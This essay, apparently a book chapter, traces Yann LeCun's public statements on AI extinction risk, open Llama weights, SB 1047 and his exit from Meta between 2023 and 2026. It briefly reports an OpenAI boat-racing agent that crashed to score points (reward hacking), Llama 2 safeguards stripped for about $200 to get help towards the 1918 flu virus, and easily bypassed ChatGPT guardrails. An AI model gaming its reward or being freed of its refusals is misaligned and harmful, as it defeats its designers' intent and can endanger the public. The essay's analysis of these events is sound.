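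LeCun's reading was defensible when he wrote it. "Not inconceivable" is compatible with a very small probability, and Bengio's warning was about society rather than the human species. But it went out of date within days. On 3 May, two days after news broke that Hinton had left Google, Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival was under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". Bengio told the Associated Press the same day that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns (Fortune, 2023), though his main concern was people exploiting the systems to destabilise democracies, which is close to what LeCun had said of him. Later in May, Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay about autonomous systems that might endanger the human species. At the end of the month, he and Hinton signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

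After that, LeCun could no longer say that Hinton and Bengio agreed with him, and began to explain why they did not. Later in 2023, he told TIME that Hinton thought language models were smarter than they are and had "all of a sudden" concluded that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. He also said that Hinton and Bengio were among the researchers who "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe".

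That autumn, LeCun wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that the "vast majority" of AI scientists and engineers shared his opinion, and he called on a "silent majority" to speak up. He cited no survey. The majority he described was also broad, including both people who thought extinction would not happen and people who thought engineers would have to prevent it.

### Le Point and the BBC

LeCun sounded quite different in a video debate that the French magazine Le Point arranged in May 2023 with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the pause letter. Grallet and Pons (2023) printed it at length in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*. LeCun said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would become at least as intelligent as humans, though it was very hard to predict when. He thought that if they could plan and set goals, they would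 have the equivalent of feelings, including fear, which in people is the anticipation of danger and a reason to look for escape. This is a little surprising, because he reassured people that machines lack the instincts of animals, but it follows from his own design for intelligent machines.

LeCun called it "ridiculous" to think that a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute somebody turned it on. In the same answer, he said that people should deploy large AI systems very carefully, slowly, and under the scrutiny of governments and the public. He wanted a certification process for products and no pause in research, as he had told Ng.

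Harari's best argument was that people survived their terrible mistakes with industrial technology, and could learn from them, only because the technology was too weak to destroy them. LeCun answered that one could say the same of every technological revolution, and that the printing press had brought religious division to Europe before it brought the Enlightenment. Harari replied that the press could not have destroyed humanity and AI could. The interviewers moved on to deepfakes, and LeCun did not respond to that point. When they asked whether AI needed the same regulation as nuclear power, LeCun said AI would not be like nuclear weapons, which are designed to kill people. On Reddit in 2014, he had cited nuclear technology as a precedent for taking a risk seriously.

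LeCun's most quoted phrase of 2023, "preposterously ridiculous", comes from a press event that Meta held in Paris on 13 June, nine days before the Munk Debate. Reports differ over what he was describing. In the BBC's article, *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't Destroy Jobs forever* (Vallance, 2023), it was experts' fears of a threat to humanity. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), it was the notion of a grave threat. Mogg's *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes more of the sentence, and there the phrase describes the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, which LeCun said was "not the way anything works in the world". This narrower version is probably right, because it leaves open the possibility that people could deliberately do great harm with AI, which he had never denied.

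On the same occasion he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though he expected this to take many years. He compared his critics to someone who asked in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The date weakens the comparison, because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, although he did not run an engine until 1937. LeCun's own proposal was at roughly the same stage when he spoke, designed but not built.

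He reassured the BBC that the machine would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realise it's not safe", you don't build it. The second point is a concession, since it implies that some machines should not be built. But in April he had told Ng that harm is very difficult to identify before it occurs. If that is true, people will often not realise that a system is unsafe until they have built it, leaving only the off switch to prevent harm.

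Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, shared his skepticism and called the conversation about existential risk "unhinged" that month. She objected that its supporters treated extinction as infinitely bad, which made it impossible to weigh any other outcome against it. This is a serious objection to some forms of the argument, but it does not apply to those that assign extinction a probability and a finite harm, such as eight billion deaths.

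### "Apocalyptic cult"

In the introduction to its 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, TIME wrote that he had dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult." The cult phrase does not appear in any of his answers, though he may well have used it elsewhere. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a similar comparison, calling doomsayers and believers in the singularity "eschatological cults" in comments that The Decoder reported next to LeCun's.

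LeCun said that many people who call AI unsafe "are naive. They have no idea." He said people who imagined others using open models for cyberattacks or to design pathogens were "in the business of being paranoid". He also said things his critics could have used. He admitted that language models had surprised him by working so well, though he considered them an exit from the road to intelligent machines. He said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", and nearly every worried expert at the time would have agreed. He also said, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent", his plainest acknowledgement on record in these years of his employer's influence.

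In the interview, LeCun said that making a superintelligent system safe was a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because there was no good design for one yet. But a moment later he said he had thought about the problem for years and saw a way to solve it. Engineers would hard-wire objectives so that the system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke the guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails would be easier than people claimed, because it resembled writing laws.

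This is a stronger promise than his 2022 design supports, because in that design a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh a safety rule. In the TIME version, the household robot with the pan of boiling water would reject every plan that endangers the child before comparing the rest, however much time the rejected plans would save. Engineers would no longer have to set weights for the safety rules, but they would still have to decide which rules to write. The rules also wouldn't help if the robot mistook the child for a chair or its world model wrongly predicted that the child would move, because the robot can only reject plans whose dangers it foresees.

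LeCun again used aviation to explain AI safety, and TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died while airliners were being made safe.

In October 2023, LeCun posted a reminder on X that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, he shared another user's "psychology of AI alarmists", which attributed a saviour complex to Musk and called Hinton an "ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist". Above it, LeCun jokingly confessed that he had giggled. The post he shared mocked his friends, whereas in 2016 he had made fun of an imaginary evil machine.

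Wired published an interview by Steven Levy in December, which AIPressRoom reposted as *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*. When Levy asked whether machines would progress from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, LeCun said there was "no question that machines will eventually be smarter than humans", and that it could take years or centuries. Levy asked whether people should then prepare for trouble. LeCun said no, because everyone would have AI assistants, and it would be like working with a staff of very smart people.

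In April LeCun had told Ng that machines would match people in every domain "in the next few decades". Eight months later he gave a journalist a range of years to centuries. He may have become less sure, or he may only have been more careful with someone who might hold him to a date. Either way, anyone who thinks superhuman machines could be years away, even if centuries are as likely, has reason to want the work on controls done soon.

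### House cats

At the start of 2024, in a post collected in *Yann LeCun Tweets*, LeCun proposed a "DeTuring Award" for people who keep trying to deter society from using computers by "scaring everyone with imaginary risks". In an interview with TIME on 26 January, he called the claim that AI could pose an existential risk "preposterous". In February, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, he said that AI was "really far from human-level intelligence" and not even at the level of a cat, though he was certain it would eventually reach human level.

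In a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, written by a critic, described him as "articulate / thoughtful", in contrast to the impression he gave on X, and presented much of what he said as worth sharing, without agreeing with all of it.

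In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control machines smarter than people, and wrote on X that the problem was urgent. His co-head, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. LeCun replied that before anyone urgently worked out how to control such systems, there should be at least the beginning of a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He said the sense of urgency showed a very distorted view of reality.

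LeCun had already asked Russell and Bengio for "a hint of a beginning of a design" in 2019, and he had used a rat for the comparison in 2017 before he used a cat. The animal comparisons are about what language models lack. A cat understands how objects move and can plan a jump, and no language model of 2024 could do the equivalent in an unfamiliar room. This is fair evidence about the timing of advanced AI but weaker evidence about its danger, because a cat's abilities are not the ones that people fear. A system that writes software and talks to millions of people could do damage on a computer network without those abilities.

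LeCun's comparison of AI with a cat came up again in a Wall Street Journal profile in October 2024. The reporter asked whether people should be afraid that AIs would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, and LeCun called the idea "complete B.S." 80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* left out the word "soon" and presented his answer as a description of concerns about AI in general. He had already responded much more mildly to concerns about jobs, weapons and the concentration of power. Days later, on 18 October, he lectured to more than a thousand people at Columbia University. His title, as given in Currin (2024), *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, asked how machines could reach human-level intelligence and yet be "steerable and safe".

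### The five questions, 2023 and 2024

A dash in the table marks a question that LeCun's remarks, as reported, leave open.

| Occasion | How far off? | How likely is catastrophe? | Preventable? | What to do now? | Those who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, April 2023 | No credible design yet | Sudden takeover "utterly impossible" | Yes, or nobody will deploy it | Wait for a design before working on controls | They frighten teenagers |
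| Le Point, May 2023 | Sure to come, date very hard to predict | Instant takeover "ridiculous" | Yes, by slow deployment under scrutiny | Certify products, keep research open | Courteous to Harari |
| BBC, June 2023 | Many years | Escape from control "preposterously ridiculous" | Yes, by an off switch or by not building it | Keep research free | They project human nature on to machines |
| TIME, 2023 | No good design yet | No existential risk from current systems | Yes, by hard-wired objectives | Accept the risks of open models | "Naive"; Hinton and Bengio can't imagine a solution |
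| Wired, December 2023 | Years or centuries | No reason to feel threatened | – | – | – |
| Reply to Leike, May 2024 | No design to match a house cat | – | – | Find a design first | A distorted view of reality |
| Wall Street Journal, October 2024 | Present models are below a cat | "Complete B.S." that they will soon be a hazard | – | – | – |

LeCun held throughout that human-level machines were not near, that they would come, and that their builders could make them safe. He had said the same in 2016, and his harsh remarks in 2023 and 2024 were mostly about particular claims, such as a takeover within minutes or a danger in the next few years. He did not say that AI could never be dangerous, although newspapers often gave that impression and he did not try very hard to correct it.

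His advice did change. In early 2015 he wanted ethics panels in place well before any AI uprising. In 2023 he favored regulating products but not research, and putting off work on controlling human-level machines until one existed. He never explained why the earlier advice had been wrong. An ethics panel would not have slowed his research, so his objection to the pause does not explain the change either.

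The change in tone is harder to measure, because his rudest remarks were on X and his most patient ones in long conversations, and he argued about AI risk in short replies much less before 2022. His interviews with The Wall Street Journal allow a fairer comparison, since the newspaper spoke to him both before and after 2022. In April 2017 he politely told it that machines were decades from matching people. In October 2024 he gave much the same estimate and swore mildly.

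In a post summarised by The Decoder, LeCun explained why he was fighting harder against people who spread fear of AI. He wrote that fear can be useful when it moves people to look for solutions, but that most people who hear that AI will destroy them feel powerless, and some turn to radical remedies such as halting progress. He described the people spreading this fear as a "relatively small number of radicals" with money from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and a good deal of influence on governments. "That is why it has become necessary to oppose them," he wrote. He cited their growing power as the reason, rather than any decline in their arguments.

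## Testimony and lobbying during the Llama releases

The influence on governments that LeCun complained of could have seriously hurt his employer, Meta. The company began distributing the weights of its Llama language models in February 2023, and a government that took the risk of extinction from AI seriously might have stopped the releases. Over the next two years, LeCun defended them before the United States Senate, on X, in opposing a California bill, and at the UN Security Council. During that time, he shifted largely from arguing against fear of AI to arguing for open models.

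### What Meta released

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and limited it to researchers, who had to apply for access and could not use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, after which anyone could copy them. In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Zuckerberg in a letter how the company had assessed the risk of abuse. Six weeks later, Meta offered the next version to nearly everyone.

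| Release | Date | Largest model | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 65 billion parameters | Research only, on application |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 70 billion | Free, also for business; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 70 billion | Much the same |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | Developers may also use its output to improve other models |
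| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 400 billion | No licence for developers based in the European Union |

Meta and LeCun called the Llama models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, disagreed because Meta's licence restricts who may use the models and for what. The licence's limit of 700 million users affects only a handful of companies, but they include Meta's largest competitors.

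LeCun was the best-known defender of Meta's open-source strategy, but it is unclear how much he had to do with the releases. The first LLaMA came from FAIR, the laboratory he had founded, but he did not co-write the paper that introduced it, and a separate product group made the later models. He told the Senate that his work did not involve developing products or policies. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that he may still have initiated the strategy.

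### Before the Senate Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified on 19 September 2023. Senators had met privately with technology executives the week before, and Fortune (2023) reported that Musk told them AI could threaten civilisation. When majority leader Chuck Schumer asked whether the government needed to regulate AI, every executive present raised a hand.

LeCun did not mention extinction or a loss of human control in his written statement. He wrote that people would use AI for "good and bad ends", and gave phishing scams and misinformation as examples of the bad ones. Three months earlier he had told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI escaping control was "preposterously ridiculous". He did not repeat or withdraw that claim before the senators. The committee had called the hearing to discuss national security and competition with China, so he could omit the subject without evading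 a question.

The statement also contains concessions that he seldom made on X. He wrote that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well language models worked. That sentence appears word for word in his TIME interview, so he may have reused his own line, or someone at Meta may have prepared it for both occasions. He then wrote that the models reasoned poorly and that no machine could learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as readily as a child.

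LeCun called the White House's voluntary commitments "a critical step". Meta and six other companies had accepted them in July, three days after the release of Llama 2. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. LeCun added that governments urgently needed to agree on common standards, including for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

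LeCun's support for red-teaming in the statement goes a little beyond what he had told Ng in April, when he wanted rules for products but not for research, because developers red-team a model before anyone builds a product on it. His view may have changed, or the statement may reflect Meta's position rather than his own. He also wrote that not every model "can or should be open sourced", without saying which models should stay closed or who should decide.

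### What the senators asked

During questioning (Hendrix, 2023), Mark Warner, the chairman, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of the founders of social media, who had promised to work out the guardrails later and, in his view, never did. LeCun replied that a model such as Llama is basic infrastructure, like the software of the internet, and is not particularly useful until somebody adapts it to a purpose.

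That answer lets him defend open release while favouring product regulation. If a downloadable model is infrastructure, product rules apply only to what companies build on it. They would not cover someone who adapts the model at home to write malware, since that person has no company and no product on the market.

Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could tell in advance if releasing a model was a good idea. LeCun did not answer directly but described Meta's precautions. For the first LLaMA, Meta had vetted the people who could download the weights. For Llama 2, it had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and an independent group inside the company had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model. Hackers at the DEF CON conference also tried to break it, and Meta offered rewards to anyone who reported a weakness. LeCun did not tell Heinrich that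 the vetting had failed within about a week because of the leak, which bore directly on the question.

LeCun's argument was stronger when he said that other open language models had been available for three years and the predicted harm had not occurred. Warner questioned this kind of evidence, saying that the same tests, if applied to Facebook before its launch, would not have revealed its effects on mental health or Russia's use of it. LeCun acknowledged that people had failed to predict some side effects of social networks, and said that the company had fixed most of them as soon as it could.

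Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raised the subject of badly specified goals. He described an AI system that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to crash the boat because that scored better than racing. Warner said this was one step away from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether the public should trust companies to do all the testing themselves.

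LeCun answered that this was why governments regulate products. He then described his objective-driven AI, which would plan its answers to satisfy "a number of constraints and guardrails" (Senate Intelligence Committee official transcript, 2023). He expected progress towards it over the following decade. He did not say how engineers would avoid writing a guardrail with the same kind of gap as the boat's points. Warner thought LeCun was still saying, more or less, "leave it to the enterprises to decide".

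Late in the hearing, Jon Ossoff asked LeCun what he was proposing. LeCun said that open release should not be compulsory, but that governments should not regulate it "out of existence" either. He then imagined AI systems reaching human level in "a decade or two", adding that the number might be wrong. By then, he said, everyone would have something like a staff of clever assistants, and nearly all information would reach people through them. He said such systems "cannot be proprietary. It's too dangerous." He said he was arguing this for himself as well as for Meta.

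This spoken answer is more useful evidence than the written statement because LeCun gave the senators a timeframe for human-level AI, which the written statement lacks. That timeframe was shorter than the word "far" suggests. Three months later, he told Wired that superintelligence could be years or centuries away.

### The accusation of October 2023

On 29 October, three days before the Bletchley Park summit was due to open, Tegmark wrote on X that nobody could refute the case for existential risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone", and asked LeCun for arguments. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. DailyAI reproduces the exchange.

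In the longer version of the post, preserved in a forum thread called *Regulate Us!*, LeCun accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted a ban on open AI research and development. He said that if the professors' campaigns succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he thought Tegmark himself would call a catastrophe. Two days later, LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping such companies. He did not think the professors were dishonest, but he was less charitable to the companies, joking the same day that at least one large technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk".

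Hassabis responded on 31 October in a CNBC interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said. He denied seeking regulatory capture and named three groups of risks: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by people who get hold of general-purpose systems (which he called a question of proliferation and access), and the control of AGI itself. He wanted to discuss the rules early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Neither report quotes a reply from Altman or Amodei.

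When Ng made a charge against large companies similar to LeCun's, Hinton wrote that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. LeCun's theory did not account for this departure, which did not fit a conspiracy of technology companies.

Suspicion of the companies predated October. Altman had told a congressional hearing in May that regulation was critical, and that month The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a related charge. It argues that talk of catastrophe distracts policymakers from regulating harms that AI has already done, whereas LeCun worried that such talk would lead to too much regulation of research.

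The claim that strict rules favour large companies is quite plausible, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can comply more easily than a start-up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same concern in July 2026, after all three men LeCun had named had published proposals for regulation. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis's plan would begin with laboratories voluntarily sharing models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release.

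The claim that the executives invented or exaggerated the danger to obtain such rules is much less plausible. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while he worked at Google. They may still favor regulation partly because it helps their companies, but they stated their fears before they had that commercial advantage.

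*The case for a little AI regulation*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, replied to critics of the new rules by arguing that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture. By the end of the Bletchley summit, Meta had joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. Any claim that such testing was a scheme to shut out competitors would therefore apply to Meta too.

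### From fear to monopoly

LeCun's posts and testimony, taken together, make an argument in five steps:

1. If people believe that AI may destroy humanity, they will not accept that anyone can download a powerful model.
2. Governments will therefore restrict research and the release of weights.
3. Only a few rich companies, on the American West Coast and in China, will be able to build AI under those restrictions.
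4. People will soon get most of their information through AI assistants.
5. Those few companies will therefore control what people read and know, which endangers democracy and the variety of human cultures.

The Decoder reported that LeCun wrote, "This is what keeps me up at night." As a remedy, he proposed that a wide public build AI platforms together, as volunteers do with Wikipedia.

The second and third steps depend on the kind of rule. A ban on releasing weights would have the effect he feared, but a requirement to test the largest models might not. The fourth was a forecast in 2023, though not a far-fetched one. If the steps do hold, he has shown that believing in existential risk has seriously harmful consequences, but not that the belief is false. He has to support the premise that AI is not dangerous in this way with his other arguments, about the wish to dominate and the competence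 of engineers.

LeCun seems to have known that the disagreement about open models depends on whether it is reasonable to believe that AI's risks are existential. When TIME told him that a Stanford researcher had compared giving away such models to making "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store", he answered that society had accepted the printing press despite its abuses because the benefits were so large. He then granted that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", but called that belief "a big jump".

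### Weights that nobody can recall

The case against open release starts with the leak of the first LLaMA, after which Meta could not correct the copies, see how people used them or switch them off. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told The Verge that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise" (quoted in Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). In December 2023 Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of Meta's social media business, told Fortune (2023) that releasing models without guardrails was "completely irresponsible".

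Llama 2's safeguards were easy to remove. That autumn, participants in a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a version whose safeguards had been removed for about $200. It gave them help towards making the 1918 influenza virus, while the ordinary version refused. This shows that training a model to refuse gives little protection once its weights are public. It is much weaker evidence that Llama 2 was dangerous, because the organisers did not compare the model's help with what the same people could have found in a library.

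Ding proposed a middle course to the senators. He agreed that openness suits basic infrastructure and helps a country spread new technology, which he thought America did far better than China. For particular powerful models, he preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, so the company can set rules and cut off people who break them. Warner noted that people had easily bypassed the guardrails of closed models such as ChatGPT. Thieves can also steal a model's weights, so keeping a model closed reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

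LeCun's main reply, as he told the committee, was that good people with AI far outnumber bad ones and have more education and resources. Hinton parodied this argument on X on 31 October, writing "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer" and adding that all should be well because the good side would always have bigger bombs.

Neither man's generalisation covers every case. LeCun is often right about software, because thousands of people can look for a flaw in a program and one repair protects everybody who installs it. Attackers have the advantage with epidemics, because one person may be able to start one and a vaccine takes months to make. So whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can help people do, and somebody has to find that out beforehand.

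### California's SB 1047

A Californian bill put LeCun's argument to the test in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, with backing from groups that included an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety. In its final form it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to:

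- write a safety plan, follow it, and hire outside auditors to check
- take reasonable care that the model did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
- be able to shut the model down
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules.

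LeCun campaigned against the bill on X from the early summer, arguing again that regulation should cover applications and not research. He warned that if the makers of a basic technology were liable for what other people did with it, they would stop developing it, and certainly stop releasing open models, which would ruin start-ups and academic research. He said the bill's supporters were acting on an illusion of existential risk that a few deluded think tanks had promoted and most researchers rejected.

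LeCun's objection about liability had merit. Wiener amended the bill so that developers would not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. But a developer would still have been responsible for versions that others had cheaply modified, and anyone could strip the safeguards from a model like Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A company publishing weights would therefore have had to consider what its model could do without safeguards, which is a much heavier burden for an open developer than for a closed one.

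His prediction that open AI would end was harder to defend. By Meta's figures, Llama 3.1's largest model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold. Every Llama model Meta had released would have fallen outside the bill, as would nearly all academic work. Later models would have exceeded the threshold, and Meta would then have had to show reasonable care or withhold the weights. It had already promised the White House to consider security risks before releasing weights, but faced no penalty for doing so badly.

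In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. They said they were deeply concerned about severe risks from the next generation of models. Wiener described the bill as a light-touch measure that held the largest developers to promises they had already made.

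The companies' positions on SB 1047 did not fit LeCun's accusation of the previous October that they wanted burdensome safety rules to keep out rivals. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as Meta did. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI and Google may have preferred federal rules that they could influence more easily, so regulatory capture remains possible, but their opposition to the bill weakens the simple version of the charge.

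Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is close to LeCun's preference for regulating applications. LeCun had wanted the bill stopped, but Newsom did not accept his view of the danger, writing that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

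### The Security Council

On 19 December 2024 LeCun briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI chaired by Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state. This time he did address existential risk, saying there was no evidence that current AI presents "any existential risk or even a significantly greater threat" than search engines and textbooks (UN Security Council, verbatim record of the *9821st meeting*, 2024).

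He then said there was "no question" that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellectual abilities, not tomorrow but probably in "the next decade or two". (In the record, those last words belong to the next sentence, on how such systems will behave, but they make more sense as a date.) He said the systems "will do our bidding and remain under our control" because guardrails would shape their behavior the way inviolable laws would shape people's.

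His estimate had not changed since the Senate hearing fifteen months earlier, but he was more definite about control. In 2023 he had described controllable AI as a research topic. In New York he told governments that superintelligent machines would obey, without mentioning that nobody had yet built the kind of system he had in mind or tested its guardrails. His comparison with search engines and textbooks applied only to current AI, but the speech asked for permanent policy. He wanted free and open models trained across many countries, and rules that would not hinder anyone developing or releasing them.

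He said people had downloaded Llama 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from it, as evidence of what openness had achieved. These figures show that Llama was popular and useful to many developers, but also that there was little anyone could do to withdraw it if a serious fault turned up.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke just before LeCun and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. LeCun had signed a letter calling for nearly the same thing in 2015, but he did not mention weapons to the Security Council. He said AI would help peace by spreading knowledge and economic growth. He may have had too little time to raise the subject, but he was well placed to remind the governments that AI researchers had asked for such a ban.

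### What Meta stood to gain

Critics could accuse LeCun of the same self-interest he alleged in others, because Meta stood to benefit in several ways from giving its models away. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by not selling access, while a free model of similar quality made it harder for OpenAI to charge for its own. The Decoder suggested that Meta might be trying to make Llama a standard platform, as Google did with Android for smartphones, and to earn money from services built on it. LeCun himself described benefits to Meta, telling the Senate that enthusiastic outsiders were sending the company feedback on Llama 2 "all the time".

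Meta also had an interest in keeping the public calm about AI. Hogg reported that in the week of the October posts, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, compared the alarm about AI to past moral panics over video games and bicycles. Meta was also poorly placed to object to lobbying in general. In US disclosure filings for 2023, it reported spending about $19 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported less than $300,000. Google's spending was closer to Meta's.

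None of this proves that LeCun argued for openness because it benefited his employer. He had defended open research in 2016, when Facebook had no language model to promote, and The Decoder pointed out that a scientist of his standing could choose where he worked. He has also kept arguing for openness without a salary from Meta. In June 2026, he gave the keynote at a UN day on open-source AI as chief science adviser to the AI Alliance (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). That is good evidence that he believes in openness, but it doesn't quite show that he is independent of Meta, which launched the alliance with IBM in December 2023.

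Working for Meta probably affected what he emphasized more than what he believed. He spoke readily about the danger of a few companies controlling AI, but rarely mentioned the 700-million-user limit in Meta's licence. He also said little about the Llama leak or the models he told the Senate should stay closed.

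## What he said as he left Meta, and since

Facebook, later Meta, paid LeCun throughout the years he argued against fears that AI would cause human extinction. If the company's interests shaped his stance, it should have shifted after he left at the end of 2025. Meta also changed its own position a few months before he left, which raises the question of whether he followed the new position while he still worked there.

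### Meta changes course

Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025, and they could not reproduce its published scores. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle News. But LeCun later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He added that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview.

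In June Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun now reported to Wang. Windows Central noted that Zuckerberg had shown interest in LeCun's world models but put the company's resources into the new division.

At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun had spent two years telling governments that closed AI in a few companies' hands was the greater danger, and his employer was now giving safety as a reason to keep some models closed. The two partly agreed, since LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that not every model should be open, but he had never given superintelligence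 as the reason.

In October Meta cut 600 jobs at Superintelligence Labs and laid off some of FAIR's senior directors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reports of LeCun's exit followed in November, and on the 19th he confirmed on Facebook that he was "planning to leave Meta after 12 years" (Channels TV, 2025). In a LinkedIn version of the post, he said Meta would remain a partner of his new company, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

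LeCun has given two consistent accounts of why he left Meta. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he said his research programme had begun inside FAIR with Zuckerberg's support, but Meta's priorities then shifted to catching up with competitors. He told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult" and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". Some people there, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, he said. "My integrity as a scientist cannot allow me to do this."

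LeCun was willing to contradict Meta in public while he worked there. In 2023, when the company was already building its AI strategy on LLMs, he told TIME that the craze for them would soon hit a dead end. But that disagreement was about which technology would work. Nothing he said against Meta's line made AI sound more dangerous, and dissent of that kind would have revealed the most about his views on risk.

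### Advanced Machine Intelligence

Less than a month after the announcement, LeCun was in talks to raise money for his company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion at that valuation in March 2026. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) calls this the largest seed round in European start-up history and names Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt among the investors. Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at FAIR, is chief executive. LeCun is executive chairman because he considers himself "too disorganized" and too old to run the company day to day.

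AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun listed understanding, memory, reasoning and planning as things LLMs lacked. The company adds safety to that list, but LeCun had called for it while still at Meta. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that were controllable and safe by design, rather than by fine-tuning like LLMs.

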